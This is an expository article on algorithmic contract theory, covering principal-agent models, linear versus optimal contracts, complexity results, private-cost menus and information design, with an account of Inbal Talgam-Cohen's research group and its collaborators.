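# Inbal Talgam-Cohen's research group and the growth of algorithmic contract theory

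## The contract problem and the people who worked on it

Algorithmic contract theory is a branch of computer science about paying for work that the payer cannot watch. It aims to compute payment schemes that lead a self-interested worker to put in the effort the payer wants. Suppose a company hires a stranger on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to proofread a text. The company sees the corrected text but not whether the worker read every line or skimmed. Leftover errors don't prove that the worker skimmed, since honest and careful workers also make mistakes sometimes, as Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan note in *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* (2014). Under a flat fee, a worker who skims earns the same for less effort. A bonus for a clean text gives the worker a reason to read carefully, but somebody has to decide how big the bonus should be and which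 results should earn it.

Economists call the company the principal and the worker the agent. How carefully the agent works is a hidden action, meaning the principal cannot observe it. Moral hazard is the agent's incentive to choose a less costly action than the principal wants. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets the agent's payment for each observable outcome. It is incentive compatible if the intended action maximizes the agent's expected payment minus the cost of effort. Computer scientists usually add limited liability, which means that payments go only from principal to agent, so the company can withhold a bonus but cannot fine the agent. A linear contract pays the agent a fixed share of the principal's reward, like a sales commission. The benchmark is the first best, the largest expected reward minus cost that any action yields. A principal who could see the action would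 get this full amount by paying exactly the cost of the best action and nothing for any other.

### How to find the best contract

In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) work through an example small enough to solve by hand. The agent has three actions, and the principal's reward is 0, 1 or 7.

| Action | Cost to agent | Chance of reward 0 | Chance of reward 1 | Chance of reward 7 | Expected reward | Expected reward minus cost |
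|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effort | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Some effort | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| Full effort | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

The first best is 4, from full effort. To see how much of it the principal can get without observing the effort, one has to deal with a jump: raise a bonus by a cent and the agent may switch to another action, with quite different rewards for the principal. The standard way round this goes back to the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983. Fix the action first, and look for the cheapest payments that make the agent choose it. Write q(i,j) for the probability that action i leads to outcome j, c(i) for the cost of action i, and t(j) for the payment after outcome j. For a given action i, the problem is then to

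- minimise the expected payment, Σ q(i,j)·t(j), summed over the outcomes j,
- subject to Σ q(i,j)·t(j) − c(i) ≥ Σ q(k,j)·t(j) − c(k) for every other action k, and t(j) ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The inequality for each k is the incentive compatibility constraint, and t(j) ≥ 0 is the limited liability constraint. The objective and constraints are linear in the payments, so the problem is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even at large sizes. The principal solves one program per action, subtracts each minimum payment from that action's expected reward, and chooses the action with the largest difference.

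In the example, "no effort" needs no payment and brings in nothing. For "some effort", an expected payment of 1 is enough (say, 2 after a reward of 7), which leaves the principal 3. "Full effort" costs more than one might expect, because the agent has to prefer it to "some effort" as well as to idleness. The inequality between the two boils down to this: the payment after a reward of 7 must exceed the payment after a reward of 1 by at least 3. So the cheapest contract pays 3 after a reward of 7 and nothing otherwise. The bonus falls due with probability 5/6, costs 2.5 on average and leaves the principal 3.5, the best of the three. (The agent is exactly indifferent between "some effort" and "full effort" at this point. By convention ties go the principal's way, and a slightly larger bonus would break the tie anyway.)

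The missing 0.5 goes to the agent, who collects 2.5 on average for an effort that costs 2. The agent gets this surplus because limited liability prevents payments from the agent to the principal. Without that limit, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 4. The agent would then keep every reward, choose full effort and break even, while the principal would earn the first-best profit. Bengt Holmström, who shared the 2016 Nobel economics prize with Hart, describes this in his prize lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), as renting the technology to the agent. It works for a risk-neutral agent, one who cares only about average earnings, but a Mechanical Turk worker won't pay upfront for a task.

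A linear contract does a bit worse here. It gives the agent a share α of the reward, so an action with expected reward R and cost c earns the agent αR − c. The agent chooses "some effort" over idleness once α reaches 1/4, and switches to "full effort" at 1/2. The principal expects to keep 3 at either threshold, which is three quarters of 4 or half of 6.

Dütting and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the optimal contract, which is why someone might settle for 3. The optimal contract depends on exact knowledge of the probabilities and costs, and small errors in them can change it. It is often hard to interpret, and sometimes it pays the agent less for a better result. Also, no contract can bring about an action if some random mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost, because the agent will always prefer one of the actions in the mixture.

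### Contract theory before 2019

The economists who built this theory mostly studied a different obstacle, the agent's aversion to risk. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, assumed a risk-averse agent because the principal can avoid moral hazard altogether when the agent is risk-neutral. Performance pay exposes a risk-averse agent to risk, and the principal has to compensate the agent for bearing it, so the contract must balance incentives against insurance. In the computer scientists' models, the agent is generally risk-neutral and the obstacle is limited liability.

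One idea that carried over intact is the role of the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an outcome is under high effort divided by how probable it is under low effort. In the lecture, Holmström shows that with two actions, the shape of the best contract depends only on this ratio. The principal pays a bonus for outcomes that point to high effort and less for the others, as a statistician weighing evidence would. Holmström calls this surprising, and it is, because the principal already knows which action the contract will induce and has nothing left to infer. In the example above, a reward of 7 is 5/3 times as likely under full effort as under some effort, and a reward of 1 is only a third as likely, so the contract pays the whole bonus for a reward of 7. It also follows that a further measurement is worth putting in a contract only if it carries extra information about the action. For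 example, a burglary is some evidence of whether the householder locked the door. If the size of the loss adds no further evidence, the insurer should charge a fixed deductible and cover the rest.

None of this explains why real contracts are so often plain percentages. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll 2015) offered an explanation that later mattered a great deal to computer scientists. Carroll's principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but not all, has no idea how likely the unknown ones are, and judges each contract by its worst case. Suppose the contract gives the agent a third of output, and some known action would earn him 400 on average. He will choose a different action only if it earns him at least that much. The principal keeps twice the agent's share, so she is sure of at least 800 on average.

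A linear contract ties the two parties' payoffs together at a fixed rate, so a minimum on the agent's earnings guarantees a minimum for the principal. Carroll proves that no other deterministic contract guarantees the principal more. Any guarantee from a nonlinear contract depends on a linear inequality between the two payoffs, and the linear contract defined by that inequality does at least as well. The guarantee can still be low. In the three-action example, Carroll's formula gives a best share of about 58 percent and a guarantee of about 1.07, compared with the 3 that a linear contract earns when the three actions are the only ones. Later work also qualified the theorem. According to *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, a principal who draws the share at random can raise the guarantee, sometimes by an arbitrarily large factor, though the contracts in the draw can still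 all be linear.

Computer scientists had begun studying contracts nine years before Carroll, starting with contracts for teams. At that time their work on incentives dealt mainly with private information, as in auctions, where bidders know what an item is worth to them and the seller doesn't. In *Combinatorial Agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan (2006) proposed a similar computational approach to hidden actions. One of their examples is a network in which each link is run by an agent who can put more or less effort into forwarding a packet. The sender sees whether the packet arrives but can't monitor the agents.

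In the basic version, each agent works or shirks, the project succeeds or fails, and the principal pays only if it succeeds. To make an agent work, the bonus must be at least the agent's cost divided by the amount the agent's effort adds to the probability of success, given what the others do. If that amount is halved, the minimum bonus doubles. The payments are therefore easy to calculate once the principal has decided whom to hire. The hard part is choosing the team, since thirty agents can form more than a billion different teams. Babaioff and colleagues proved that if an algorithm can only query the success probability of one team at a time, it cannot always find the best team with a number of queries polynomial in the number of agents.

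The best team depends heavily on the technology. If every subtask has to succeed, the principal goes straight from hiring nobody to hiring everybody as the project becomes more valuable. If one success is enough, the principal adds agents one by one. For the every-subtask case, they also compared the total welfare a principal could achieve by dictating the agents' actions with the welfare under the best contracts. The worst-case ratio between the two grows without limit as the team grows.

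In 2014, Ho, Slivkins and Vaughan took up a different problem. In practice, the proofreading company wouldn't know its workers' costs or skills, so it couldn't write down the linear programs. In their model, a new, anonymous worker arrives each round, the company posts a contract, and it learns only the quality of the result. They treat this as a "bandit" problem, in which each possible contract is one arm of a slot machine. Their algorithm tries contracts in coarse groups, then subdivides the groups that look promising. After T rounds, the total shortfall against the best contract in a chosen set of candidates grows roughly like T to the power (d+1)/(d+2), where d measures how hard the instance is. With d = 1 that is T to the two thirds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee covers only contracts that never pay less for a better result, and Ho and colleagues give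 a case where such contracts are not optimal.

Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, credits the 2006 work with pioneering the research agenda, and names Ho and colleagues and the 2019 paper by Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen as early influences on it. Feldman co-wrote the 2006 paper, so this account is not independent. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, written at the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow, also starts the computational branch with combinatorial agency, and describes the 2024 survey by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen as codifying it. Novikov relied heavily on language models to collect the material, so the agreement is somewhat weaker evidence. By either account, the computational study of contracts began thirteen years before Talgam-Cohen's first paper on approximation.

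### The people

Inbal Talgam-Cohen came to the subject through two of its central figures. Tim Roughgarden advised her doctorate at Stanford and Michal Feldman supervised her postdoc, according to Tel Aviv University's *Prof. Inbal Talgam Cohen*, a profile that predates her first faculty post. According to the university's current profile, she completed her doctorate in 2016, moved to the Technion in Haifa in 2018 and took up her post in Tel Aviv in 2023. Roughgarden co-authored the 2019 paper with her, and Feldman co-authored the surveys. Paul Dütting, the third regular co-author, works at Google Research in Switzerland. Nir Rosenfeld, who works on machine learning at the Technion, joined later through a shared interest in contracts for learning tasks.

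Talgam-Cohen kept a visiting position at the Technion, and Talgam-Cohen describes the group as spanning both institutions. A European Research Council grant for algorithmic contract design, running from 2023 to 2028, supports it. On the group's page, *AGENT Group* (for Algorithmic Game and EcoNomic Theory), she listed these doctoral students, postdocs and visitors in mid-2026, along with six current master's students and several former ones:

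| Name | Position in the group | Other supervisor or host | Next post, where listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tal Alon | Doctoral student | | |
| Zohar Barak | Doctoral student | | |
| Batya Berzack | Doctoral student | Rotem Oshman | |
| Omri Porat | Doctoral student | | |
| Gilad Shmerler | Doctoral student | Hadas Shachnai | |
| Roi Bar-Zur | Postdoc | | |
| Shiri Ron | Postdoc | | |
| Shaul Rosner | Postdoc | Michal Feldman | |
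| Konstantin Zabarnyi | Former doctoral student | Yakov Babichenko | Postdoc at Yale |
| Ganesh Ghalme | Former postdoc | | Indian Institute of Technology, Hyderabad |
| Xin Huang | Former postdoc | | Kyushu University |
| Dima Ivanov | Former postdoc | | |
| Eden Saig | Former visitor | Nir Rosenfeld (doctorate) | Caltech |
| Chang Wang | Former visitor | | Northwestern University |
| Magdalen Dobson | Former visitor | | Carnegie Mellon University |

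Saig's CV lists Rosenfeld as his doctoral adviser at the Technion, though he has written repeatedly with Talgam-Cohen and could be mistaken for her student. He began the doctorate after working as a research scientist at Facebook from 2017 to 2022. The Technion's *Warm Congratulations to Dr. Eden Saig on Receiving the Prestigious Zuckerman Fellowship* (2026) confirms that Rosenfeld supervised him and that he is now a postdoc at Caltech.

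Alon is a long-standing member of the group. The bibliography *Tal Alon* covers 2020 to 2025, and Talgam-Cohen still counted Alon among the doctoral students in 2026. Zabarnyi has finished the doctorate and won a best-dissertation award in 2025, but contracts were a side interest. Zabarnyi's student page at the Technion lists the main subject as Bayesian persuasion, the study of how someone with information should choose what to reveal.

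The group overlaps with Feldman's in Tel Aviv. Both professors host Rosner. Gal-Tzur, a doctoral student at the same university who also specialises in contract design, is advised by Feldman and is not on Talgam-Cohen's list.

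## 2019 to 2025: the first theorems and the growth of a field

Firms often pay plain commissions even though a linear program could compute a contract that earns them more. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, set out to justify the commissions. (Later work usually dates the paper to 2019, when it appeared at EC, a leading conference on economics and computation.)

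One of their examples gives a good reason to distrust the linear program, because the optimal contract it finds can pay less for a higher reward. The agent has four actions, and the possible rewards are 1, 1.1, 4.9, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The optimal contract pays about 0.15 for a reward of 4.9, 3.93 for 5, 2.04 for 5.1, and nothing for 5.2. A salesperson paid this way could earn more by cancelling an order after reaching 5.2. Still, the principal keeps 2.95 on average under this contract. The best linear contract gives the agent a share of zero and leaves the principal 2.01, about a third less.

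### Linear contracts when only averages are known

Part of their defence resembles Carroll's, but in their model no action is completely unknown. The principal knows the possible rewards and the cost and average reward of every action, but not how the rewards are distributed around each average. They prove that a linear contract then gives the principal the highest guaranteed payoff of any contract with limited liability.

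The argument is short. Under a linear contract only the averages matter, both to the agent's choice and to what the principal keeps, so her payoff is the same whatever the spread. Now take any other contract, and suppose that every action leads either to the lowest possible reward, which is zero, or to the highest. The payments for everything in between never fall due. A straight line runs through the two payments that remain, so the contract works exactly like a fixed fee plus a share of the reward. The agent gets the fee whatever he does, so it has no effect on his choice, and the principal does better to drop it. That leaves a linear contract. (If the contract pays less for the highest reward than for zero, the agent has no reason to work, and the principal might as well pay nothing.)

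In the earlier three-action example, with average rewards of 0, 4 and 6, the best contract paid a bonus of 3 after a reward of 7 and left the principal 3.5 on average. If only rewards of 0 and 7 actually occur, at rates that keep the averages the same, the bonus amounts to a 3/7 share of the reward. The agent needs a 1/2 share to choose full effort, so he chooses only some effort, and the principal gets about 2.29. A linear contract with a 1/2 share earns her 3 under both the original rewards and the changed ones.

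The assumption is a little strange, since a principal who knew every average exactly would usually have seen enough results to know something about the spread too. But it is easier to interpret than a set of completely unknown actions, and in this example the guarantee is nearly three times Carroll's.

### How far a linear contract can fall short

A principal who knows the distributions can usually do better than a linear contract. Dütting and colleagues measured how much better by building a family of cases in which linear contracts do badly. One such case has three actions, each of which leads to its reward with certainty.

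| Reward | Cost to agent | Reward minus cost | Share needed | Agent's gain at that share | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1.8 | 1 |

The agent moves from the first action to the second once the share of the reward covers the extra cost. The second action costs 8.1 more and adds 9 to the reward, so the share must be 0.9. The third costs another 89.1 and adds 90, so the share must be 0.99. Each time, the larger share cancels the principal's gain from the larger reward, and she is left with 1. If she instead pays 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing for any other reward, the agent just breaks even on the third action and she keeps 2.8, the full first best.

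A fourth action in the same pattern would have a reward of 1000 and a cost of 996.3. The agent would choose it only for a share of at least 0.999, which again leaves the principal 1, while the first best rises to 3.7. With tenfold steps, each new action adds 0.9 to the ratio between the best contract and the best linear one. With bigger steps, each adds nearly 1, so the ratio can get arbitrarily close to the number of actions.

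With n actions, the first best is at most n times the principal's payoff from the best linear contract. As the agent's share of the reward rises from 0 to 1, he switches at certain points to an action with a higher reward and a higher cost. He is indifferent when he switches, so any joint surplus the switch adds goes to the principal, and her payoff at that point is at least as large as the addition. When the share reaches 1, the agent keeps the whole reward, so he chooses the first-best action. The surplus of the starting action and all the later additions therefore sum to the first best. There are at most n of these amounts, so the largest is at least 1/n of the total.

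A job may have thousands of possible actions, so Dütting and colleagues also bound the loss by the range of expected rewards. They sort the actions into classes, with expected rewards from 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Treating all actions in a class as one multiplies the loss by at most two. If the highest expected reward is a million times the lowest, there are 20 classes, and a linear contract loses at most a factor of 40. In a version of the table where rewards double at each step, it loses a factor of about 10 over that range, so the logarithmic bound is right up to a constant. A similar bound holds for the range of costs. No such bound exists for the number of outcomes, because the loss can be arbitrarily large with only three.

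A linear contract can do very badly only if there are many actions and wide ranges of both rewards and costs, so Dütting and colleagues call these results surprisingly positive. Still, a guarantee of one third for three actions would not persuade many companies. The bad cases are rather artificial, though. In the table, the agent needs 99 percent of the revenue before he will do the best job, and the principal can tell from the reward exactly which action he took. Linearity is also not the only cause of the loss, which can still reach a factor of n − 1 in the worst case when a contract is only required never to pay less for a better result.

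### Jobs with too many outcomes to list

All of this assumes that the principal can compute the optimal contract. In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2020) studied jobs with too many possible outcomes to list. Suppose an agent sells 40 products, each of which sells independently with a probability that depends on the agent's effort. There are over a trillion possible sets of sales, and the linear program has a payment variable for each.

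With n actions, some optimal contract has at most n − 1 positive payments, so the difficulty is finding which outcomes to pay for. This is easy with two actions, working and shirking. The principal pays for the set of sales with the highest likelihood ratio, which she finds by including each product that work makes more likely to sell. With three actions, the set must have a high likelihood ratio against a mixture of the other two actions. Sales are not independent under a mixture, so she can no longer consider each product separately. The problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that no fast algorithm solves it in every case unless P = NP.

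Dütting and colleagues get round this by relaxing the incentives slightly. They scale all amounts of money so that no action has an expected reward above 1, and assume that the agent takes the principal's preferred action if it earns him at most δ less than his best alternative. They justify this partly on psychological grounds, since workers often put in more effort than their contract gives them a financial reason to, and finding the best response to a complicated contract takes effort too. For any fixed number of actions, they give an algorithm that finds a contract of this kind that earns the principal at least as much as the best strictly incentive-compatible one. Its running time is polynomial in the number of products and in 1/δ.

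The algorithm works on the dual of the linear program, which has only n − 1 variables but one constraint for every outcome. It doesn't need to list the constraints if a subroutine can find one that a proposed solution violates. The subroutine must find the outcome that is least likely under the mixture relative to the intended action. Doing this exactly is NP-hard, but Dütting and colleagues can do it to within a factor of 1 + δ. They tighten every constraint by that factor beforehand, which keeps the solution valid for the original dual, because the usual remedy of shrinking the solution a little doesn't work on these constraints. The tightening becomes the agent's tolerance of δ in the contract. A principal who wants strict incentives can convert the contract, but she loses some of her payoff. With δ = 0.01, she keeps 90 percent of it, minus 0.09.

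When the number of actions can grow, it is NP-hard, for any constant c, to find a strictly incentive-compatible contract that earns at least 1/c of the optimum. The proof starts from a variant of the table above. Suppose hard work costs the agent 8.1 and always brings in 10, while shirking costs nothing and brings in 10 one time in ten. If the principal sees only the reward, she has to offer a bonus of 9 to make hard work worthwhile, because a shirker would also collect the bonus a tenth of the time. She keeps 1, while the first best is 1.9.

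Dütting and colleagues then add worthless products whose sales serve only as evidence. Each product stands for a variable in a logical formula, and each way of shirking stands for a clause. If some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause, the corresponding set of sales never occurs under any kind of shirking. The principal can pay only when that set occurs, and she keeps the full 1.9. If every assignment leaves at least about an eighth of the clauses unsatisfied, every set of sales is nearly as likely, on average across the kinds of shirking, as it is under hard work. The sales contain almost no evidence, so she again gets only about half the first best. An algorithm that found good contracts could therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. Longer versions of the table increase the gap from a factor of two to any constant factor.

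In this construction, though, no real company could offer the optimal contract, which earns the full 1.9. With 40 products, hard work produces the winning set about once in a trillion times, so the bonus for a job that costs the agent 8.1 would be nearly nine trillion. The theorem rules out a fast way to match this impractical optimum.

Linear contracts do better under the relaxed incentives. For any constant δ, some linear contract earns a constant fraction of the first best, regardless of the number of actions n. Under strict incentives, linear contracts can guarantee no more than a 1/n fraction. The constant is still small, and with δ = 0.1 the formula guarantees about 6 percent.

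### Combinatorial contracts, a line without Talgam-Cohen

In 2021 a different team, Dütting, Ezra, Feldman and Thomas Kesselheim, took up the opposite case, with simple outcomes and many actions. In *Combinatorial Contracts*, a project succeeds or fails, and one agent can take any combination of n actions. With only two outcomes, some linear contract is always optimal, so the principal chooses just one number. The hard part is predicting which of the 2ⁿ combinations the agent will pick.

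Feldman gives an example with three actions that add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the chance of success and cost the agent 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The agent takes each action once their share of the reward reaches the action's cost divided by its contribution, which is 1/3, 1/2 and 4/5. If success is worth 1, the principal keeps 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2 on average at those shares, so she should offer one half. She only has to check these three shares, rather than all eight combinations of actions.

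The actions here don't affect each other. More often, an action adds less when the agent is already doing others, a property called submodularity. Dütting and colleagues prove that the principal can still find the best share quickly under a stricter condition from the theory of markets, "gross substitutes". As the share rises, the agent either adds one action or replaces one with a more expensive one, and this can happen only about n² times. For submodular projects in general, finding the best share is NP-hard. An approximate solution is easier to find, and *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) later improved the method with an algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the optimum, provided it has a way to find the best combination at given prices.

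An agent who chooses actions under a given share faces the same problem as a bidder who chooses a bundle of goods at posted prices, where each price is the action's cost divided by the share. Researchers could therefore apply two decades of work on auctions to contracts. The 2021 team made this connection, and in 2023 the same four researchers presented algorithms for near-optimal team contracts.

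Slides for a talk at SLMath, a mathematics institute in Berkeley, sort the early papers by topic. Talgam-Cohen is an author of all five papers listed under multiple outcomes, but of none listed under teams or multiple actions. She later co-wrote a paper on teams, *Transparency in Team Contracts* (Dütting, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies a principal who knows more than the team about the project's chances of success. If the agents' efforts substitute for one another, telling them everything costs the principal at most a factor of 4/3 compared with the best mix of secrecy and pay. If the efforts complement one another, the loss can be unlimited.

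### The tutorial, the grants and the survey

The group's claims of priority were fairly narrow at first. In the 2019 paper, Dütting and colleagues claimed to be the first to study simple contracts in terms of approximation, and they listed three earlier lines of computational work on contracts. A year later, Dütting and colleagues wrote that Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan had pioneered the computational study of contracts.

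To draw more researchers into the field, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen (2019) gave a two-hour tutorial, *Contract Theory*, at EC in June 2019. It was for computer scientists who knew about auctions but had "not yet seriously considered contracts". Talgam-Cohen taught the classic economics, and Dütting taught robustness, approximation and complexity. In their announcement, they said the topic was timely because work was moving to online platforms and because contract theory had the same gaps that computer scientists had spent 15 to 20 years filling in auction theory. Contract theorists had given little attention to computation, and their optimal designs were often too complex to use. The announcement also noted that interest in contracts had been growing for a few years.

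The grant descriptions used bolder language. The main objective of ALGOCONTRACT, Talgam-Cohen's European Research Council project, is "to establish a new research field", according to *Algorithmic Contract Design*, an entry in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. Feldman has a separate grant from the same council, worth €2 million according to TAU Trust. Its CORDIS description traces the field to a "pioneering 2006 paper" that Feldman co-wrote. Both projects had to compete for money, so neither description is a neutral history.

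CORDIS lists 17 publications for ALGOCONTRACT. Nine concern contracts, and the rest cover subjects such as fair division and consumer harm. Dütting is an author of three of the nine and Feldman of one, the survey, so the group did most of its contract work under the grant with other people, many of them students. The council and other European programmes have since funded further projects in the area, including one listed on CORDIS about principals who coordinate agents over time.

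Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen published their survey, *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, in the last days of 2024. It brings together the separate lines of work, from linear contracts and teams to private types and machine learning, in about 200 pages. It quickly became the usual reference. *Auctions with Contract Design* (2026) and *Welfare in Envy-free Contracts* (2026) both cite it for background, and the second also cites the 2019 paper for approximation and the 2020 paper for complexity.

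Such citations are weak evidence of influence. Most are a single sentence in a list of related work, which shows that the citing researchers knew of a paper but not that they needed it. Some come from close collaborators. *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) credits Dütting and co-authors with being among the first to take an algorithmic view, but Ezra, who was on the 2021 team, co-wrote it. Citations to "Dütting et al." are also ambiguous, because Dütting belongs to both lines of work. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Linear Contracts* (2026) builds on a 2025 paper under that name, apparently one that Dütting wrote with Feldman and two others. Citation counts also can't establish whether computer scientists would have turned to contracts anyway as work moved online.

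In an October 2025 overview, Feldman names Babaioff and co-authors as the pioneers and credits the 2019 paper with a particular tool, a picture of how an agent switches actions as the agent's share rises. Feldman calls this tool especially useful for combinatorial contracts, and the 2021 algorithm works by stepping through those switching points. Talgam-Cohen and Dütting both commented on a draft of the overview, so they had a chance to object.

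The same picture helps explain a 2023 result by Zhu and co-authors, which Dütting and colleagues describe in their introduction to the field. A principal who has to learn by trial and error can find the best linear contract fairly quickly, because a share slightly above the best one costs her only slightly more. With general contracts, a small error in the payments can cost her much more, and learning becomes extremely slow as the number of outcomes grows. The 2019 paper didn't include this reason for preferring linear contracts.

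Researchers with no evident tie to the group have also studied new questions about guarantees. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) considers an agent who hides some of his abilities before the principal writes the contract. If he can also misstate his costs, he can take the entire first best. If the principal can verify the costs, her share can still be tiny, but it is at least on the order of 1/log L of the first best, where L is the range of expected rewards. The 2019 paper has the same logarithmic dependence for linear contracts.

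## 2020 to 2024: students take contracts to private information and machine learning

In the models so far, the principal knows what each action costs the agent. A brand that hires an influencer to make a sponsored video usually doesn't. One influencer may need an afternoon and another a week, and both can say it was hard work. The brand therefore doesn't know how much effort the influencer puts in or what that effort costs them. Economists had mostly studied these problems separately, hidden effort in contract theory and private costs in auction theory. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen, 2021) combines them.

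### Agents with private costs

In their model, each action takes a known number of units of effort, and the agent has a private type, which is his cost per unit. The principal knows how common each type is, but not which type the agent has. She offers a menu in which the type the agent reports determines both a list of payments and a recommended action. He can lie about his type, ignore the recommendation, or do both.

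In their running example, an agent can choose one of three kinds of work or do nothing, which yields a reward of zero. Half of the agents have a cost of 1 per unit of effort, and the other half a cost of 4.

| Work | Units of effort | Reward to principal | Cost to low-cost agent | Cost to high-cost agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Medium | 3 | 10 or 30, equally likely | 3 | 12 |
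| Heavy | 10 | 30 | 10 | 40 |

One menu that works pays agents who report a low cost 14 for a reward of 30, and pays the others 4 for a reward of 10. Low-cost agents do heavy work and high-cost agents do light work, which leaves the principal 11 on average. A low-cost agent earns 4, but would earn only 3 by claiming a high cost and doing light work.

If the principal could observe the agent's work, this would be a procurement auction. Roger Myerson's 1981 theory implies that she could then induce an assignment of work to types if and only if it is monotone, meaning that agents with lower costs never get less work. Alon and colleagues show that when actions are hidden, monotonicity is still necessary but no longer sufficient.

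Suppose the principal wants medium work from everybody, which is monotone. Let d be the difference between the payments for a reward of 30 and a reward of 10. Medium work costs a high-cost agent 8 more than light work and raises the chance of a 30 by one half, so d must be at least 16. Heavy work costs a low-cost agent 7 more than medium work and raises that chance by another half, so he will stay with medium work only if d is at most 14. No d meets both conditions. Separate payment lists for high-cost and low-cost agents don't help either. The lists would have to pay the same on average for medium work, or everyone would ask for the better one. Even then, a low-cost agent would claim a high cost and do heavy work.

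In general, the principal can induce an assignment of actions to types unless the types jointly have a cheaper plan of false reports and different actions that would produce the same pattern of outcomes as the honest assignment under each report. In the example, low-cost agents could do heavy work and high-cost agents light work, with each claiming either type half the time. Under both reports, the principal would see rewards of 10 and 30 equally often, as she would if everyone reported honestly and did medium work. The plan costs 10 + 4 = 14 in total, compared with 3 + 12 = 15 for the honest assignment. With only one type, the condition becomes the older one that no mixture of other actions can produce the same pattern of outcomes at a lower cost.

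Alon and colleagues prove this with linear programming duality, which also gives a fast way to check any given assignment and find its cheapest payments. When the number of actions is fixed, the best menu can be found in polynomial time by listing all the monotone assignments, solving a linear program for each, and keeping the most profitable. With 50 types and four actions, there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments, but only 23,426 are monotone. The number of monotone assignments still grows quickly with the number of actions.

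The private information here is a single number, which can make the problem easier. Guru Guruganesh and co-authors had studied agents whose private type determines how their actions lead to outcomes, and had found that the best menu is hard even to approximate with a fixed number of actions. The single-number problem may not be much easier beyond a few actions, however, since *A Reduction from Multi-Parameter to Single-Parameter Bayesian Contract Design* (2024) reduces the general problem to it.

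### Why uncertainty helps linear contracts

When costs are known, a linear contract can lose a factor equal to the number of actions. Alon, Dütting and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts*, found that this loss largely disappears once the principal is unsure enough about the agent's costs. (They presented the paper at EC in 2023.)

The result is simplest when agents' costs per unit of effort are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. If the principal wants more effort from an agent with cost c, she also has to pay more to every agent with a lower cost, because they could all claim to have cost c. With an even spread, this doubles the cost of effort to her, so she wants each agent to maximise the reward minus twice his cost. An agent who receives half the reward maximises half the reward minus his cost, which leads to the same choice. A 50 percent commission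 is therefore the best possible contract, provided that no action is worth twice what it would cost the least efficient agent.

In the earlier worst case, with ten actions and rewards of 1, 10, 100 and so on, the best linear contract earned the principal 1 out of a first best of 9.1. Multiplying all the costs by a random number between 0 and 2 that only the agent knows leaves the average costs unchanged, but a linear contract that splits the reward equally then earns the principal about half of the first best.

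A weaker guarantee holds for any distribution of costs that starts at zero and in which higher costs are never more common than lower ones. By giving the agent half the reward, the principal gets at least a quarter of the first best. Under this contract, an agent with cost c/2 makes the choice that an agent with cost c would make if he kept the whole reward, which is the first-best choice for cost c. The principal keeps only half of each reward. She loses at most another half because the halved costs span a range half as wide, and costs in that range are at least as common as the costs twice as high.

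If the lowest cost is above zero, the guarantee also requires that the most efficient agents not account for nearly all of the first best. For example, if agents whose costs are at most three times the lowest contribute no more than a third of the first best, some linear contract earns at least a ninth of the first best. Alon and colleagues advise against taking such constants literally. They consider it more important that the loss no longer grows with the number of actions.

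A wide spread of costs isn't sufficient, though. In one job they construct, costs range evenly from 1 to 100, but only agents with costs barely above 1 are worth employing, so the principal knows the relevant cost almost exactly and the old loss returns. The result therefore explains commissions in jobs where many kinds of agent would be useful, but has little bearing on jobs for a few specialists. Optimal menus also have drawbacks in this model. They may need a separate entry for every type, and the principal's profit under them can fall when agents become more efficient.

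### Choosing what the principal sees

In the earlier models, the principal sees the result of the work, and nobody chooses how closely that result reflects the effort. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (2022; EC 2024), by a team including Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, gives this choice to a regulator. The regulator decides which signals each action can produce and how often. The principal sees only the signal and writes whatever contract suits her best.

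The regulator can bring about any action whose reward minus cost is at least that of the lowest-cost action. She can also divide the surplus almost as she likes, as long as the agent doesn't lose money and the principal gets at least the profit available from paying for the lowest-cost action.

The regulator needs only two signals, "pass" and "fail". In the three-action example from the start, full effort costs the agent 2 and brings in 6 on average. If the agent passes only after full effort, the principal pays 2 for a pass and keeps 4. Suppose the regulator makes the test worse, so that an agent who puts in less effort still passes 60 percent of the time. Slacking then earns the agent 60 percent of the bonus on average, at no cost, so the principal has to raise the bonus to 5 to make full effort worthwhile. The agent nets 3 and the principal keeps 1, which she accepts because she would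 otherwise get nothing. The agent does the same work under both tests, and the worse test only moves money from the principal to the agent.

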